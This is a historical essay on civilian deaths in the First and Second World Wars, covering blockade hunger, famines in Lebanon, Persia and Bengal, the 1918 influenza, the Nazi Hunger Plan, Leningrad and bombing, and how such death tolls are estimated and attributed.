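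Children in 1918 were on average 1.8 centimetres shorter than children of the same age had been in 1914, and in 1919 they were 0.57 kilograms lighter. Working-class children suffered most. In 1918 they were still falling behind, while richer children had begun to recover, probably because richer parents could buy food on the black market. By 1923 working-class children were taller than before the war, which Cox attributes mainly to foreign food aid.

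This evidence refutes historians who claimed that the war did little harm to Germans' physical health. The loss of height was about a third of the 5.1-centimetre gap between upper-class and working-class children, which was serious but not on the scale of a great famine. But nobody measured the children who died, and heights can't show how much of the hunger came from the blockade and how much from German policy. Cox's *The blockade in the first World War* still gives the death toll as a range, from 424,000 to 763,000, or 0.5 to 1 per cent of the population.

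### Mount Lebanon

In Mount Lebanon, a self-governing district of the Ottoman Empire with about 400,000 people, famine killed a far larger share. Farmers had planted much of their land with mulberry trees, whose leaves feed silkworms, and bought most of their grain from the Syrian interior or from abroad. They paid for it with silk exports and money from relatives who had emigrated to the Americas.

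Locusts arrived in the spring of 1915 and stripped crops across Syria and Palestine. In August the Allies declared a blockade of the coast from the Aegean to the Egyptian frontier. It stopped grain ships, silk exports and most of the money sent by emigrants, so people lost both the grain from overseas and the income they needed to buy grain inland.

Grain from the interior was scarce too. The Ottoman army requisitioned wheat and pack animals for its campaigns, and its commander in Syria, Cemal Pasha, restricted the movement of grain. The railways gave troops priority over food and were short of fuel. Merchants held back their stocks while prices soared, and farmers were reluctant to sell for government paper money that lost value every month.

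Historians most often put the deaths in Mount Lebanon at about 200,000, half the population, although some estimates are nearer to 100,000. Nobody kept complete records, and the totals include deaths from typhus and other diseases. In greater Syria, perhaps 500,000 people died out of about 4 million. The rest of the region had the same locusts, army and blockade, so Mount Lebanon's higher losses probably reflect its dependence on bought food. Germany, which produced about 80 per cent of its calories at home before the war, lost around 1 per cent of its people under a blockade by the same navies.

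According to one published estimate, at least 1.5 million civilians died from famine and malnutrition in the whole Ottoman Empire, not counting the Armenian genocide. Prost thought such estimates might be exaggerated and probably included influenza deaths.

### Persia

Persia, today's Iran, declared itself neutral in November 1914 but had no army strong enough to keep others out. Russian, Ottoman and British forces fought one another on its territory and occupied parts of it. All of them needed grain, fodder and pack animals. The country had almost no railways, so merchants relied on the same mules and camels to carry food to districts that were short of it.

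Drought ruined harvests. Russian soldiers looted villages as their army fell apart after the 1917 revolution, and landowners and dealers hoarded grain. Many people starved from 1917 to 1919, while typhus, cholera and influenza spread among them.

Estimates of the number of deaths in Persia range from several hundred thousand to 10 million. The highest comes from the historian Mohammad Gholi Majd, who argued that 8 to 10 million people died out of a prewar population of about 20 million. Many writers give about 2 million. Persia held no national census until 1956 and had no general registration of deaths, so all these estimates depend on guesses about its population.

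Majd, like Franz in his work on the Thirty Years' War, subtracted the population afterwards from the population before. If 11 million people were alive in 1919, a pre-war population of 20 million means 9 million were missing, one of 13 million means 2 million, and one of 11.5 million means 500,000. A tolerable error in the population estimate can therefore cause an enormous error in the estimate of deaths.

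The economist Julian Bharier worked backwards from later population figures to estimate that there were about 11 million people in 1914. If he was roughly right, Majd's death toll is impossible, since it would have left almost nobody alive. But Bharier assumed a steady rate of growth, so his figures can't show how many people died in the famine years.

Influenza further complicates the count. The historian Amir Afkhami estimated that it killed between about 900,000 and 2.4 million Persians, and argued that famine and existing illness had made them more vulnerable. If the upper end of his range is right, influenza alone could account for the commonly cited total of 2 million deaths.

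### Was influenza a war death?

Estimates of the influenza pandemic's worldwide death toll range from about 17 million to 50 million or more. Prost argues that historians should not count civilian victims as war losses if their country's medical care remained normal, because they would have caught the disease and died in the same numbers without the war. Influenza killed more than half a million people in the United States, where there was no fighting. Neutral Spain, Sweden and Switzerland had severe epidemics, and India, far from the main fronts, lost more than 10 million people.

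He makes a strong case that hunger does not explain the deaths. On the figures above, influenza killed about 0.5 per cent of Americans, who were well fed, and about 0.3 per cent of Germans, who were not. The two counts are not exactly comparable, since the German one covers only civilians in 1918. The ages of the victims also fit poorly with hunger as the main cause. Strachan (2020) observes in *Counting the cost of the 1918-19 pandemic* that influenza, like the war, disproportionately killed the young and fit.

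Crowding and troop movements are harder to dismiss as causes of influenza deaths. In 1918, influenza killed about 7 of every 100 people aboard the New Zealand troopship *Tahiti*, but fewer than 1 in 100 in New Zealand as a whole. Part of this difference is due to age, because the ship was full of young men. In August 1918 a deadlier wave broke out at almost the same time in Brest, Boston and Freetown, three ports busy with wartime shipping. Peacetime ships would have carried the virus too, though probably more slowly and with fewer sick men packed together.

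The evolutionary biologist Paul Ewald proposed that conditions on the Western Front favoured deadlier strains of influenza. A person who is very ill with influenza normally stays in bed and infects few others, which favours milder strains. On the Western Front, armies moved their sickest men through crowded trains and hospitals, exposing many others. If Ewald is right, the war may have caused most of the pandemic's deaths, even in neutral countries. However, nobody can test what would have happened without the trenches, and a virus can become deadlier for other reasons.

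The influenza deaths in Samoa show how hard it is to separate the war from other causes. New Zealand had seized the western islands from Germany in 1914, and its military administration let an infected steamer from Auckland dock in November 1918. About a fifth of the islands' population died. The governor of nearby American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of influenza. The war had put New Zealand in charge of the western islands, but the infection arrived on an ordinary merchant ship, and a quarantine would have kept it out.

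Even the rules for counting soldiers' deaths are debatable. Prost includes about 32,000 French soldiers who died of influenza, because life in the trenches may have weakened them. He excludes some 38,000 American soldiers who died of illness before leaving the United States, arguing that they were well fed and had proper medical care. But many caught influenza in crowded training camps that existed only because of the war, so there is a good case for counting at least some of them.

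Simple arithmetic rules out one widely read estimate, which attributed 408,000 French civilian deaths to influenza. Prost checked it against the registers for unoccupied France, which recorded 583,000 civilian deaths in 1917, 722,000 in 1918 and 617,000 in 1919. With 1917 as the baseline, the excess for the next two years is 173,000. The baseline is itself a war year, but deaths in 1917 would have to be implausibly far above normal for the estimate to be right.

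Including influenza raises the German ratio of indirect to direct deaths by about a quarter with the Reich Health Office's count, and by about half with the 1928 study's. The direct deaths in the table are Germany's 2,037,000 military dead, some of whom died of disease.

| Source of civilian deaths | Ratio without influenza | Ratio with 209,000 influenza deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Study of 1928 (424,000) | 0.21 | 0.31 |
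| Reich Health Office (763,000) | 0.37 | 0.48 |

All four ratios are far below the 4 to 1 that *The Many Victims of War* proposed for recent conflicts, because weapons killed so many soldiers. The ratio is much higher if only civilians are counted. Air raids and the Russian invasion of East Prussia killed perhaps two or three thousand German civilians, so even the lower estimate gives well over a hundred indirect deaths for each direct one.

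Worldwide, influenza deaths can outnumber all the others combined, depending on the estimate used and the share attributed to the war. One estimate of the war's toll is 9.7 million civilian and 9 million military deaths, though Ó Gráda says in *The Hidden Victims* that this is too low. Treating all the civilian deaths as indirect and all the military ones as direct gives a ratio of indirect to direct deaths of about 1.1. This is crude, because many civilians died in massacres and many soldiers died of disease. Adding 17 million influenza deaths to the indirect total raises the ratio to about 3, and adding 50 million raises it to 6.6. If the war was responsible for only a tenth of those 50 million, the ratio is about 1.6. These sums may count some deaths twice, because most estimates of civilian losses already include influenza.

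### Whose aims the deaths served

British policy towards German civilians hardened during the war. In the autumn of 1914 the government expressly did not intend to starve them and treated food as contraband only if it was going to the armed forces. In March 1915, after Germany began to sink merchant ships around Britain without warning, the Allies banned all goods travelling to or from Germany. By early 1917, according to Kramer, a British official was describing the policy as one of "starving Germany".

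The Allies meant to make German civilians hungry so that Germany would give in, though they would have been satisfied if it had done so before anyone died. In the two-by-two table of cause and intent, deaths from the blockade therefore belong near those from a deliberate siege, and the victims were not bystanders in the strict sense. Deaths from price ceilings and the shortage of farmhands belong in the unintended column, which contains most of the German dead if Kramer's shares are right.

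The Allies maintained the blockade after the armistice of November 1918 so that Germany could not resume the war. They let in some food from March 1919 and lifted the blockade in July. During these months the German army held 1.5 million tons of food while working-class families in the cities went hungry.

Whether the famine in Mount Lebanon was deliberate is still in dispute. The Allies aimed their coastal blockade at the Ottoman war effort and had nothing to gain from the deaths of silk farmers, many of whom were Christians sympathetic to France. Some Lebanese writers accused Cemal Pasha of deliberately starving the district because he doubted its loyalty. Requisitions and failed transport would have caused a famine even without such a plan, and people in more loyal districts also starved.

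Majd also accused Britain of deliberately starving Persia, but few other historians accept this. The occupying armies wanted grain, mules and control of the roads, and the deaths of Persian villagers did not help any of them win. Bengal later suffered a similar famine when a distant war disrupted its food supply. Of the cases in this war, Persia most resembles what some writers fear from a war between AI systems, because its people belonged to neither side and died when other powers used up what Persians needed to live.

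## The Second World War: when killing was deliberate

In the First World War, most of the civilians who died outside the genocides and massacres died of hunger and disease. If that holds for total wars in general, civilian deaths are mostly a side effect of disrupted farms, railways and clinics. The Second World War is the hardest test of this claim because it was the largest total war ever fought, and some governments set out to kill civilians with weapons and by starving them.

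Historians' estimates of the number of dead differ by tens of millions. They generally run from 60 to 80 million, according to *Why World War II Was History’s Deadliest War* (Piesing, 2026). EBSCO's *Casualties of World War II* gives nearly 70 million, including about 40 million civilians. An older scholarly estimate gives only 25.5 million civilians and 15 million combatants, which Ó Gráda considers much too low. He puts civilian deaths in the two world wars together at more than 60 million, perhaps 65 million, compared with about 35 million in the older totals.

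China is one of the largest sources of uncertainty about the war's death toll. Gerlach (2024), in *Famines and Imperialism*, reports estimates of China's war dead ranging from 14 million to 35 million. The gap of 21 million is about as large as most estimates of the war's total deaths from hunger.

### Civilian deaths by cause

The table gives rough ranges for civilian deaths and leaves out soldiers and prisoners of war. The rows can't be added up because many people belong in more than one.

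| Cause | Estimated civilian deaths | Main overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger and related disease | 17–21 million | Holocaust, forced labour |
| The Holocaust | 5.5–6 million | Hunger, killings in the Soviet Union |
| Deliberate killing in the occupied Soviet Union | up to 7.4 million | Holocaust |
| Forced labour and deportation, Soviet citizens only | 3–4 million | Hunger |
| Bombing of German and Japanese cities | 0.6–1 million or more | Few |

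Some deaths belong in more than one row of the table. A Jewish woman who starved in the Warsaw ghetto belongs in the first two rows, and a Jewish man whom German police shot near Kyiv belongs in the second and third. The table has no row for massacres in China, because a total that could be 14 million or 35 million is too uncertain to divide by cause.

The Holocaust killed about half of the 11.4 million Jews in Europe. That is roughly 15 per cent of all civilian deaths if the war killed 40 million civilians, and nearly a quarter if it killed only 25.5 million. Most of the victims were shot or gassed, so their deaths were direct, and killing them was the purpose. Jones (2018), in notes on the historian Timothy Snyder's *Bloodlands*, gives a wider count of German killing, in which about 10 million people were shot, gassed or deliberately starved without ever entering a concentration camp, and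 another million died in the camps. The 10 million include Soviet prisoners of war, who were soldiers.

Forced labour killed people mainly through hunger, cold and exhaustion, so nearly everyone in that row could also be counted under hunger. The row combines about 2.2 million Soviet civilians who, by the official Russian count, died as labourers in Germany, 974,000 prisoners of the Soviet Gulag, and more than half a million members of ethnic minorities whom the Soviet government deported. The last two groups were killed by their own state, and some of the prisoners would have died in peacetime too.

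### Twenty million deaths from hunger

Many writers take their figure for hunger deaths from *The Taste of War*, by the historian Lizzie Collingham. She wrote, in a passage quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Battle for Food in World War II*, that at least 20 million people died of starvation, malnutrition and associated diseases. *Food as a weapon of war*, a review in Maclean's, compares this with 19.5 million military deaths and at least 10 million civilian deaths from atrocities or collateral damage.

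The comparison probably counts some people twice. The same review reports that starvation caused 60 per cent of Japan's 1.7 million military deaths, or about a million soldiers. Another review, The Irish Times' *Food, famine and the Front*, treats the deaths of 2.35 million Soviet prisoners of war as part of a German starvation policy. If Collingham's total includes both groups, about 3.4 million of her 20 million were soldiers and 16.6 million were civilians.

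A worldwide figure like this can only be a sum of estimates for individual famines, such as those listed in the World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025).

| Hunger deaths connected with the war | Estimate (millions) |
|---|---|
| Famines in China, Java, Bengal and Vietnam | 11.4 |
| Occupied Ukraine, Belarus and western Russia | 4.1 |
| Soviet prisoners of war | 3.3 |
| Japanese soldiers | 1.4 |
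| German prisoners in Soviet hands | 1.1 |
| Deportees and other civilians in the Soviet Union | 1.1 |
| Soviet famine of 1946–47 | 1.1 |
| Leningrad | 1.0 |
| Polish Jews | 1.0 |
| Other civilians in Poland, Greece, Spain and the Netherlands, and displaced people in eastern Europe | 1.3 |
| Total | 26.8 |

Without the soldiers and prisoners of war, the total is 21 million, the upper figure for hunger in the first table. The list also includes a famine in Sichuan that killed 5 million people between 1934 and 1937. The total excludes it because most of the famine came before Japan's full-scale invasion of China in July 1937.

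Some of the entries are very uncertain. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2024), an edition from a few months earlier, gave 9 million for occupied Ukraine, Belarus and western Russia instead of 4.1 million. This revision alone lowered the total by 4.9 million, a quarter of Collingham's figure. The list also attributes all 3.3 million deaths of Soviet prisoners to hunger and slave labour, although German troops shot many of them.

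A VoxEU column on food in the war gives lower numbers for several famines. Its estimates, which include Soviet prisoners of war, add up to about 15 or 16 million deaths during the war. It counts only 2 million deaths in China, because it covers a single province there, and it leaves out Polish Jews and Japanese soldiers who starved. Ó Gráda's own table comes to between 20 and 21 million up to 1947. Collingham's 20 million is therefore a reasonable estimate, though the evidence would also fit a total several million higher or lower.

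"Starved" is also too narrow a word for many of these deaths. According to the VoxEU column, most famine victims in Europe and Japan died of starvation itself, but elsewhere most died of infectious diseases.

### How demographers counted the Soviet dead

The Soviet Union lost more people than any other country, unless the highest estimates for China are right. Stalin announced 7 million deaths, slightly fewer than Germany's, and Khrushchev later raised the number to 20 million. Harrison (2017), in *Counting the Soviet Union's War Dead*, calls both numbers fabrications. Under Gorbachev, the state statistical agency had three demographers, Andreev, Darskii and Khar'kova, calculate the loss from population records. They did this separately for people alive in mid-1941 and for children born during the war.

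| Millions of people | Alive in July 1941 | Born during the war |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 196.7 | 16.4 |
| Still alive at the end of 1945 | 159.5 | 11.0 |
| Died | 37.2 | 5.4 |
| Would have died anyway | 11.9 | 4.1 |
| Excess deaths | 25.3 | 1.3 |

The two excesses add up to 26.6 million, about one in eight of the pre-war population. The demographers used each age group's 1940 death rate as the baseline. If death rates would have been a tenth lower without the war, the excess would rise by 1.6 million.

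The population figures are uncertain too. The Soviet Union held no census between 1939 and 1959, officials had inflated the 1939 results, and the country's borders changed. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, points out that the 26.6 million includes about 600,000 emigrants, so the death toll is nearer 26 million. The blog adds that the toll could be as low as 25 million if the demographers overlooked the Poles who left. Harrison cites two scholars who think the demographers had already allowed for this emigration by using a lower pre-war population, in which case subtracting the Poles again would be a mistake.

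Igor' Ivlev, one of two Russian researchers who have proposed very different totals, put the dead at 42 million in 2017. Harrison examined where the additional 15.4 million deaths came from and found that more than half came from Ivlev's larger pre-war population. A planning document's figure of 199.9 million already included soldiers, but Ivlev read it as civilians only and added 5.1 million soldiers. Another 5.2 million of the additional deaths came from assuming too few normal deaths.

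The historian Viktor Zemskov proposed a lower Soviet total in 2012. *A Note on Viktor Zemskov's Estimate of Soviet Fatalities* (Orton, 2025) gives it as 16 million, made up of 11.5 million military and 4.5 million civilian deaths. Harrison's test is also a problem for low totals. If only 16 million people died because of the war, another 10.6 million must have emigrated, died normal deaths or never existed.

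Nobody directly counted civilian deaths across the whole Soviet Union. Historians subtract military deaths from total deaths, so any error in the military count changes the civilian one. The official figure of 8.7 million military deaths leaves 17.9 million civilians. Zemskov's 11.5 million would leave 15.1 million, and the 19.4 million that Ivlev used would leave 7.2 million. EBSCO gives a range of 10.4 to 13.3 million civilian deaths.

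Russia's official breakdown counts 13.7 million deaths among civilians who came under German occupation. About 7.4 million were killed deliberately, 2.2 million died as forced labourers in Germany, and 4.1 million died from hunger, disease and lack of medical care. The remaining 4 million or so deaths presumably include those in Leningrad and those from hunger or illness behind Soviet lines, along with any errors in the military count.

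On these figures, the occupiers deliberately killed nearly twice as many Soviet civilians as died of hunger and disease. If the breakdown is roughly right, it is strong evidence against the idea that total wars kill civilians mainly by accident. Zemskov's figure for all Soviet civilian deaths is lower than the official number of deliberate killings alone, so the two can't both be correct unless he used a much narrower definition. The 4.1 million figure for hunger looks better supported, since the World Peace Foundation has the same number and the VoxEU column gives about 4 million, but all three may come from the same official source.

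### The Hunger Plan

Hunger had helped bring about Germany's collapse in the previous war, and the Nazi leadership wanted to prevent this happening again. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Hidden Victims of the Extended World War 1914-1945*, that was why the Nazis took food from eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. The London Review of Books' *The Taste of War* reports that Collingham describes the hunger as "exported".

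German officials drew up the plan early in 1941, before the invasion. They divided the Soviet Union into southern farming regions with surplus grain, and the northern regions and industrial cities that depended on it. German troops would feed themselves from the occupied land. The officials planned to send the surplus to Germany and leave none for the north and the cities. Harrison explains that the planners saw no further use for the city population or industrial workers. They expected up to 30 million people to die.

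Prisoners of war were among the first victims. Germany captured 3.3 million Soviet soldiers in the second half of 1941, by its own records, and 2 million of them had died by February 1942. Weapons and Warfare's *WWII Soviet War Losses* (2008) reports that by May 1944 Germany had taken 5.8 million prisoners, of whom 3.3 million had died. Most died from hunger, forced labour or shooting. Soviet records show only 2.3 million soldiers missing or captured in 1941, so the death rate is uncertain, but on either count Germany killed prisoners in its camps on an enormous scale.

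Civilians starved as the German army and administration requisitioned food. According to the VoxEU column, about 4 million people starved in the occupied regions, or 7 million including prisoners of war. Ukraine lost more than 3 million people to famine, nearly 8 per cent of its population. In Germany, food consumption stayed at about 3,000 calories a person a day throughout the war.

According to the column, the Hunger Plan itself "never materialised", because the deaths fell far short of 30 million. Harrison sees no reason to think Germany would have missed its target if it had won. Both can be true, since the German army never conquered all the territory the plan covered.

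Most of these deaths belong in the same cell of the two-by-two table as deaths from a deliberate siege, because they were indirect and intended. The planners wanted the grain, but their calculation worked only if the people who had been eating it stopped eating. A commander who cuts a power line may hope that the hospital has a generator, but the planners had nothing to gain if the cities found food elsewhere. Some famine deaths under occupation fit this description less well because they followed from scorched-earth tactics or fighting near the fields, and no estimate separates them from the rest.

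### The siege of Leningrad

In September 1941 German forces cut the last land route to Leningrad, now St Petersburg, while Finnish troops held the line to the north. The city had about 3 million inhabitants. The Germans shelled and bombed it but did not storm it, and Hitler ordered his forces to refuse any surrender, because accepting one would have meant having to feed the city's people.

The city authorities rationed food, and by late November people without jobs received 125 grams of bread a day, much of it made from substitutes. Death rates were highest in the first winter. Lorries brought some food across frozen Lake Ladoga and took people out, and by the second winter far fewer people remained to feed. Soviet troops ended the siege in January 1944.

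Gerlach puts the number of civilian deaths in Leningrad between 600,000 and 1 million, a fifth to a third of the original population, and notes that most of the city's prison inmates starved. Soviet public health measures prevented major epidemics but could not prevent starvation, which was the main cause of death. In the towns of the Thirty Years' War, by contrast, crowds of refugees died of plague and typhus.

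Ó Gráda treats Leningrad as the clearest case of an intentional famine. Unlike the Allies who blockaded Germany in the First World War, the Germans were not trying to force a surrender, so the people of Leningrad couldn't have saved themselves by giving up.

### Bombs and lost food

Strategic bombing, meaning air attacks on an enemy's cities and industry, could in principle have caused many more indirect deaths than direct ones. Arthur Harris, who commanded Britain's bombers, hoped to do more than kill people with explosives. Harris's stated aims, quoted in a review of Ó Gráda's book, included "the destruction of houses, public utilities, transport and lives" and the creation of a vast number of refugees.

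Estimates of direct deaths from bombing vary. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study from the end of the war, attributed about 305,000 deaths in Germany and 330,000 in Japan to bombing, including the atomic bombs. Gerlach puts the combined number at 1 million or more. The textbook chapter *Casualties and War Crimes* gives more than 600,000 for German civilians alone, which is near the top of the range. Allied bombers also killed tens of thousands of people in France, Italy, Romania, Hungary and China.

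Far fewer people seem to have died because bombing cut off their food, water or transport. In Germany, rationing worked and few people starved to death during the war. In Japan, consumption fell from about 2,000 calories a day before Pearl Harbor to 1,900 in 1944 and 1,680 by the end of the war. Tuberculosis and beriberi, a disease caused by lack of vitamin B1, became more common, and children grew less. But the VoxEU column reports no famine deaths in Japan during the war.

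Famine killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in the second half of 1945. Even if bombing had caused all of these deaths, that would be only about 0.3 indirect deaths in Tokyo for each direct death from bombing across Japan. Bombing caused only some of them, because the sinking of Japan's merchant ships and the loss of its overseas territories also cut off food. Including deaths from hunger outside Tokyo would raise the ratio, as would including any extra deaths from disease that nobody attributed to the raids.

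The ratio was low partly because both governments kept functioning during the bombing. They distributed rations, and about 10 million Germans and 8 million Japanese moved away from the areas under attack. Germany also had food it had taken from occupied countries. Some of the people who starved in Ukraine died, in effect, because food went to German cities during the air war, though no count of bombing deaths would include them.

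Ó Gráda calculates that perhaps 90,000 patients starved in German mental hospitals, although Germany had enough food to keep them alive, and that about 40,000 starved in French ones.

The timing of the war's end also mattered in Japan. The VoxEU column describes famine as imminent when American leaders decided to use the atomic bombs. If the war had lasted through another winter, with the ports closed and the railways under attack, hunger might have killed more Japanese civilians than the bombs did.

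### How far the claim holds

Hunger was probably the largest cause of civilian deaths in the war, but it isn't clear that it caused most of them. If hunger and related disease caused 17 to 21 million of 40 million civilian deaths, 19 to 23 million civilians died in other ways. Counting all those other deaths as violent gives 0.7 to 1.1 indirect civilian deaths for each direct one. If soldiers are included, hunger caused 20 to 27 million of 70 million deaths, and the ratio is 0.4 to 0.6. These ratios are somewhat too low because some of the other deaths came from disease, but these figures give no reason to think the true ratio was close to four to one.

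Many of the hunger deaths were also intended. The World Peace Foundation lists 9.9 million deaths under the Hunger Plan, more than a third of the total of 26.8 million. Of those 9.9 million, 6.6 million were civilians and the rest were prisoners of war. About 14 million civilians died of hunger for other reasons, a little over a third of the 40 million civilian dead. This is a generous upper limit for bystanders, since it includes the minorities whom Stalin deported. About four-fifths of the 14 million died in China, Java, Bengal and Vietnam.

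Gerlach would not accept that such deaths were mere side effects. In an openly polemical chapter, he argues that the Allies killed more than 10 million non-combatants, most of them the Allies' own citizens or colonial subjects. He reaches this total by including deaths from famines under Allied rule, arguing that ruthless exploitation had created the conditions for those famines. This is a good argument for holding governments responsible, but it does not show that they wanted these people to die, and in several cases the deaths plainly helped nobody.

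In 1938, Chinese troops broke a dyke on the Yellow River to stop a Japanese advance and flooded about 70,000 square kilometres of their own country. The flood killed between 400,000 and 900,000 Chinese and drove at least 3 million from their homes. According to Gerlach, it killed no Japanese soldiers, and it delayed the fall of Wuhan only briefly.

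## The Bengal famine of 1943: deaths far from the fighting

Bengal was a province of British India that is now Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. About 2 million people died in a famine there in 1943 and 1944. Japanese aircraft bombed Calcutta and a few other cities, but the armies fought across the border in Burma. History Today's *The Bengal Famine of 1943* describes a government scientist who travelled 120 miles down the Brahmaputra River in October 1943, a few hundred miles west of the Japanese, and saw dead and dying people on both banks all the way.

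Most of the victims were poor villagers, many of them landless labourers. They had no say in the war, because the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, had declared India at war in 1939 without consulting its elected politicians. As British subjects, they fit the definition of a bystander less well than the villagers of neutral Persia. But their deaths helped neither side, and British officials asked for food partly because the famine was damaging the war effort. Bengal's famine is much better documented than Persia's because Bengal had a census and death registers.

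### From the fall of Rangoon to the price of rice

Bengal had little food to spare even in peacetime. Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, calculates that a normal rice crop of 9 million tons gave each adult man, or the equivalent, about a pound a day, or fewer than 2,000 calories.

Japan captured Rangoon in March 1942 and cut off Burma's rice exports. Burma had supplied only a small share of Bengal's rice, but Ceylon and other parts of India had depended on Burmese imports, and their buyers now competed for Indian rice. In January 1943 the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, told Bengal's chief minister to produce more rice for Ceylon "even if Bengal itself went short".

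The British feared that Japan would invade along the coast. On military advice, officials removed rice they considered surplus from three coastal districts, and the army confiscated about 45,000 boats big enough to carry ten people. According to official figures, the officials removed little rice. The loss of the boats probably did more harm, because the delta had few good roads. Fishermen and boatmen lost their living, and moving rice became more expensive.

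War spending raised prices further. Britain bought much of what it needed in India on credit, to be repaid after the war, and the Indian authorities printed rupees against that credit. Factory workers and contractors in Calcutta had more money to spend, but there were fewer goods to buy. In three north Indian cities the cost of living for working-class families more than doubled between January 1942 and January 1944. Many farm labourers in eastern Bengal received their wages in cash, which bought less rice every month.

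From early 1942 provincial governments banned food exports to protect their own people. In June 1943 a maund of rice, about 37 kilograms, cost 30 rupees in Chandpur in eastern Bengal, 18 in neighbouring Bihar and 6 in Sind, in the west of India. Officials in Delhi had planned for Bengal to receive 370,000 tons of rice from the rest of India in the year from December 1942, but it received 44,000 in the first seven months. The governor of Bihar said he believed in free trade but would accept complete control in such a crisis.

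Calcutta produced more than half of India's war goods and employed up to a million people in war industries. When Japanese air raids in December 1942 caused panic in the city, officials seized rice from mills and warehouses to feed these "priority classes". War workers also got subsidised food, while villagers had to buy what was left at market prices.

Natural disasters worsened the shortage. A cyclone in October 1942 killed about 14,500 people and flooded coastal fields, and the fungal disease brown spot attacked the winter rice crop, the largest of the year. Military secrecy delayed the response. News of the cyclone took nearly two weeks to reach a senior minister in Bengal's own government, and officials hid the full extent of the damage until January because the details might have helped the Japanese.

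The price of rice in Calcutta doubled between November 1942 and April 1943, to about 20 rupees a maund. By mid-October, sellers in the eastern district of Mymensingh were openly asking 50 or 60. For months the authorities insisted that the province had enough food and that hoarders were to blame. They never formally declared a famine, which would have committed them to handing out rations they did not have. A new viceroy, Lord Wavell, took office in October 1943 and had the army deliver food to the villages. In December a record harvest began to bring prices down.

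### Did Bengal run out of rice?

The economist Amartya Sen argued that a shortage of food did not cause the famine. By his calculation, the rice supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 per cent above that of 1941, when there was no famine. In his account, people starve when they lose their "entitlement" to food, meaning their ability to grow it, buy it or receive it from others. In Bengal, inflation and speculation had pushed the price of rice beyond what rural labourers could pay. Sen persuaded many economists to study who could afford food as well as how much there was.

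His percentages depend on crop statistics that officials distrusted at the time, and nobody knew how much rice remained from the previous year. The official Famine Inquiry Commission estimated in 1945 that Bengal had been short of about three weeks' supply, or 6 per cent of a year's supply. One leading merchant put the shortage at a million tons, about 11 per cent. Bengal's agriculture minister had announced a much larger deficit in February 1943, saying that Bengal had 6.9 million tons of rice and needed 9.3 million.

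Ó Gráda thinks the shortage was real, though he accepts that its size is unknowable, and he rejects the idea that merchants caused the famine by holding back rice. His best evidence comes from the government's searches for hoards. In June 1943 local committees and 30,000 temporary workers surveyed stocks in the countryside, and in August officials visited 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah. The rural search found a little over 300,000 tons, enough to feed Bengal for about twelve days, and the provincial government said almost none of it was surplus. The stocks in Calcutta would have lasted the city a month.

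Only 43 of the 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July concerned rice, though the authorities had little trouble catching hoarders of other goods. Prices also suggest that merchants weren't holding large stocks of rice. If they had been, they would have had to sell them when the next harvest came in, and prices would have fallen further than they did. Villagers may have hidden some rice from the searchers, but it is hard to believe they hid enough to feed millions.

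This evidence weakens Sen's claims about speculation more than his wider argument. The harvest had fallen most in western Bengal, yet nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths occurred in the east. Ó Gráda compared 24 districts and found that the fall in farm output did not explain where death rates rose most. Death rates rose more in densely populated districts and less in those with higher youth literacy, which he took as a sign of better living standards. Eastern districts normally imported rice, and in 1943 traders could not or would not move enough there. He concedes that this supports Sen's approach. The two explanations are compatible because even a moderate shortage can raise prices so far that the poorest people can't buy food.

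The economist Peter Bowbrick is less conciliatory. In *Toxic Famine Research* (2020), he accuses Sen of relying on false statistics and says that bad economics can kill millions in a food crisis. His language is extreme, but he is right that such mistakes can be deadly. A government that believes it has enough food will look for hoards instead of importing grain, as officials did in the first half of 1943.

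*Drought and Famine in India, 1870-2016* (Mishra et al., 2019) combined weather records with simulations to reconstruct how dry India's soil had been. It linked five of the period's six major famines to drought, but not the famine of 1943. The Wire reported this as a finding that Churchill's policies had caused the famine. Mishra himself blamed a "complete policy failure" in Al Jazeera's *Churchill's policies to blame for 1943 Bengal famine* (2019).

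The study rules out drought but not crop failure, because cyclones and floods can destroy rice, and the fungus spread in warm, damp weather. Much of western Bengal had more rain than usual in the autumn of 1942. The above-normal rain that Al Jazeera mentions fell between June and September 1943, too late to affect the crop that failed. It watered the record crop that helped end the famine. A reconstruction of soil moisture also cannot measure the effect of government policy.

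### The War Cabinet and the ships

Delhi's food department warned London of a coming crisis in December 1942. Leo Amery, the British minister responsible for India, blamed hoarding for months, but on 31 July 1943 he asked the War Cabinet, the small group of ministers who ran Britain's war, to send grain. The ministers answered that hoarding was the real problem. They offered 100,000 tons of barley from Iraq and at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which was to be held in Ceylon until further instructions. On 24 September they decided that they could not divert ships to carry grain to India before its next harvest.

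The July offer equaled only about six days' food for all of Bengal. But if it had all reached the poorest 5 million people, each could have had a pound of grain a day for two months.

Defenders of the War Cabinet point to the shortage of ships. The historian Mark Tauger notes that Germany, Japan and their allies sank 230 merchant ships in the Indian Ocean between January 1942 and May 1943. Bowbrick adds that the Allies needed ships for the invasion of Normandy. The historian Tirthankar Roy puts more blame on Bengal's food minister, H. S. Suhrawardy, for insisting that the province had enough rice.

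These arguments explain London's caution early in 1943 better than its refusal that September. By then the viceroy was urgently demanding imports, and General Auchinleck, who commanded British forces in India, had told London that food was at least as important as munitions. Ó Gráda concludes that the authorities knew of the shortage and lacked the political will to take food or ships from the war effort. Diverting ships would have hampered the war effort, but nobody has shown that shipping 150,000 tons of grain would have changed the course of the war.

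Prejudice probably played a part. Amery recorded in his diary Churchill's opinion that, at least for the war effort, it mattered less if "under-fed Bengalis" starved than if "sturdy Greeks" did. When Amery asked for ships again in November, Churchill first complained that Indians were "breeding like rabbits". The journalist Madhusree Mukerjee went further and inferred a will to punish India from the ministers' decision to send Australian wheat flour to Ceylon, the Middle East and southern Africa instead. The shipping lists prove that India had a low priority but can't establish whether anyone wanted Indians to die.

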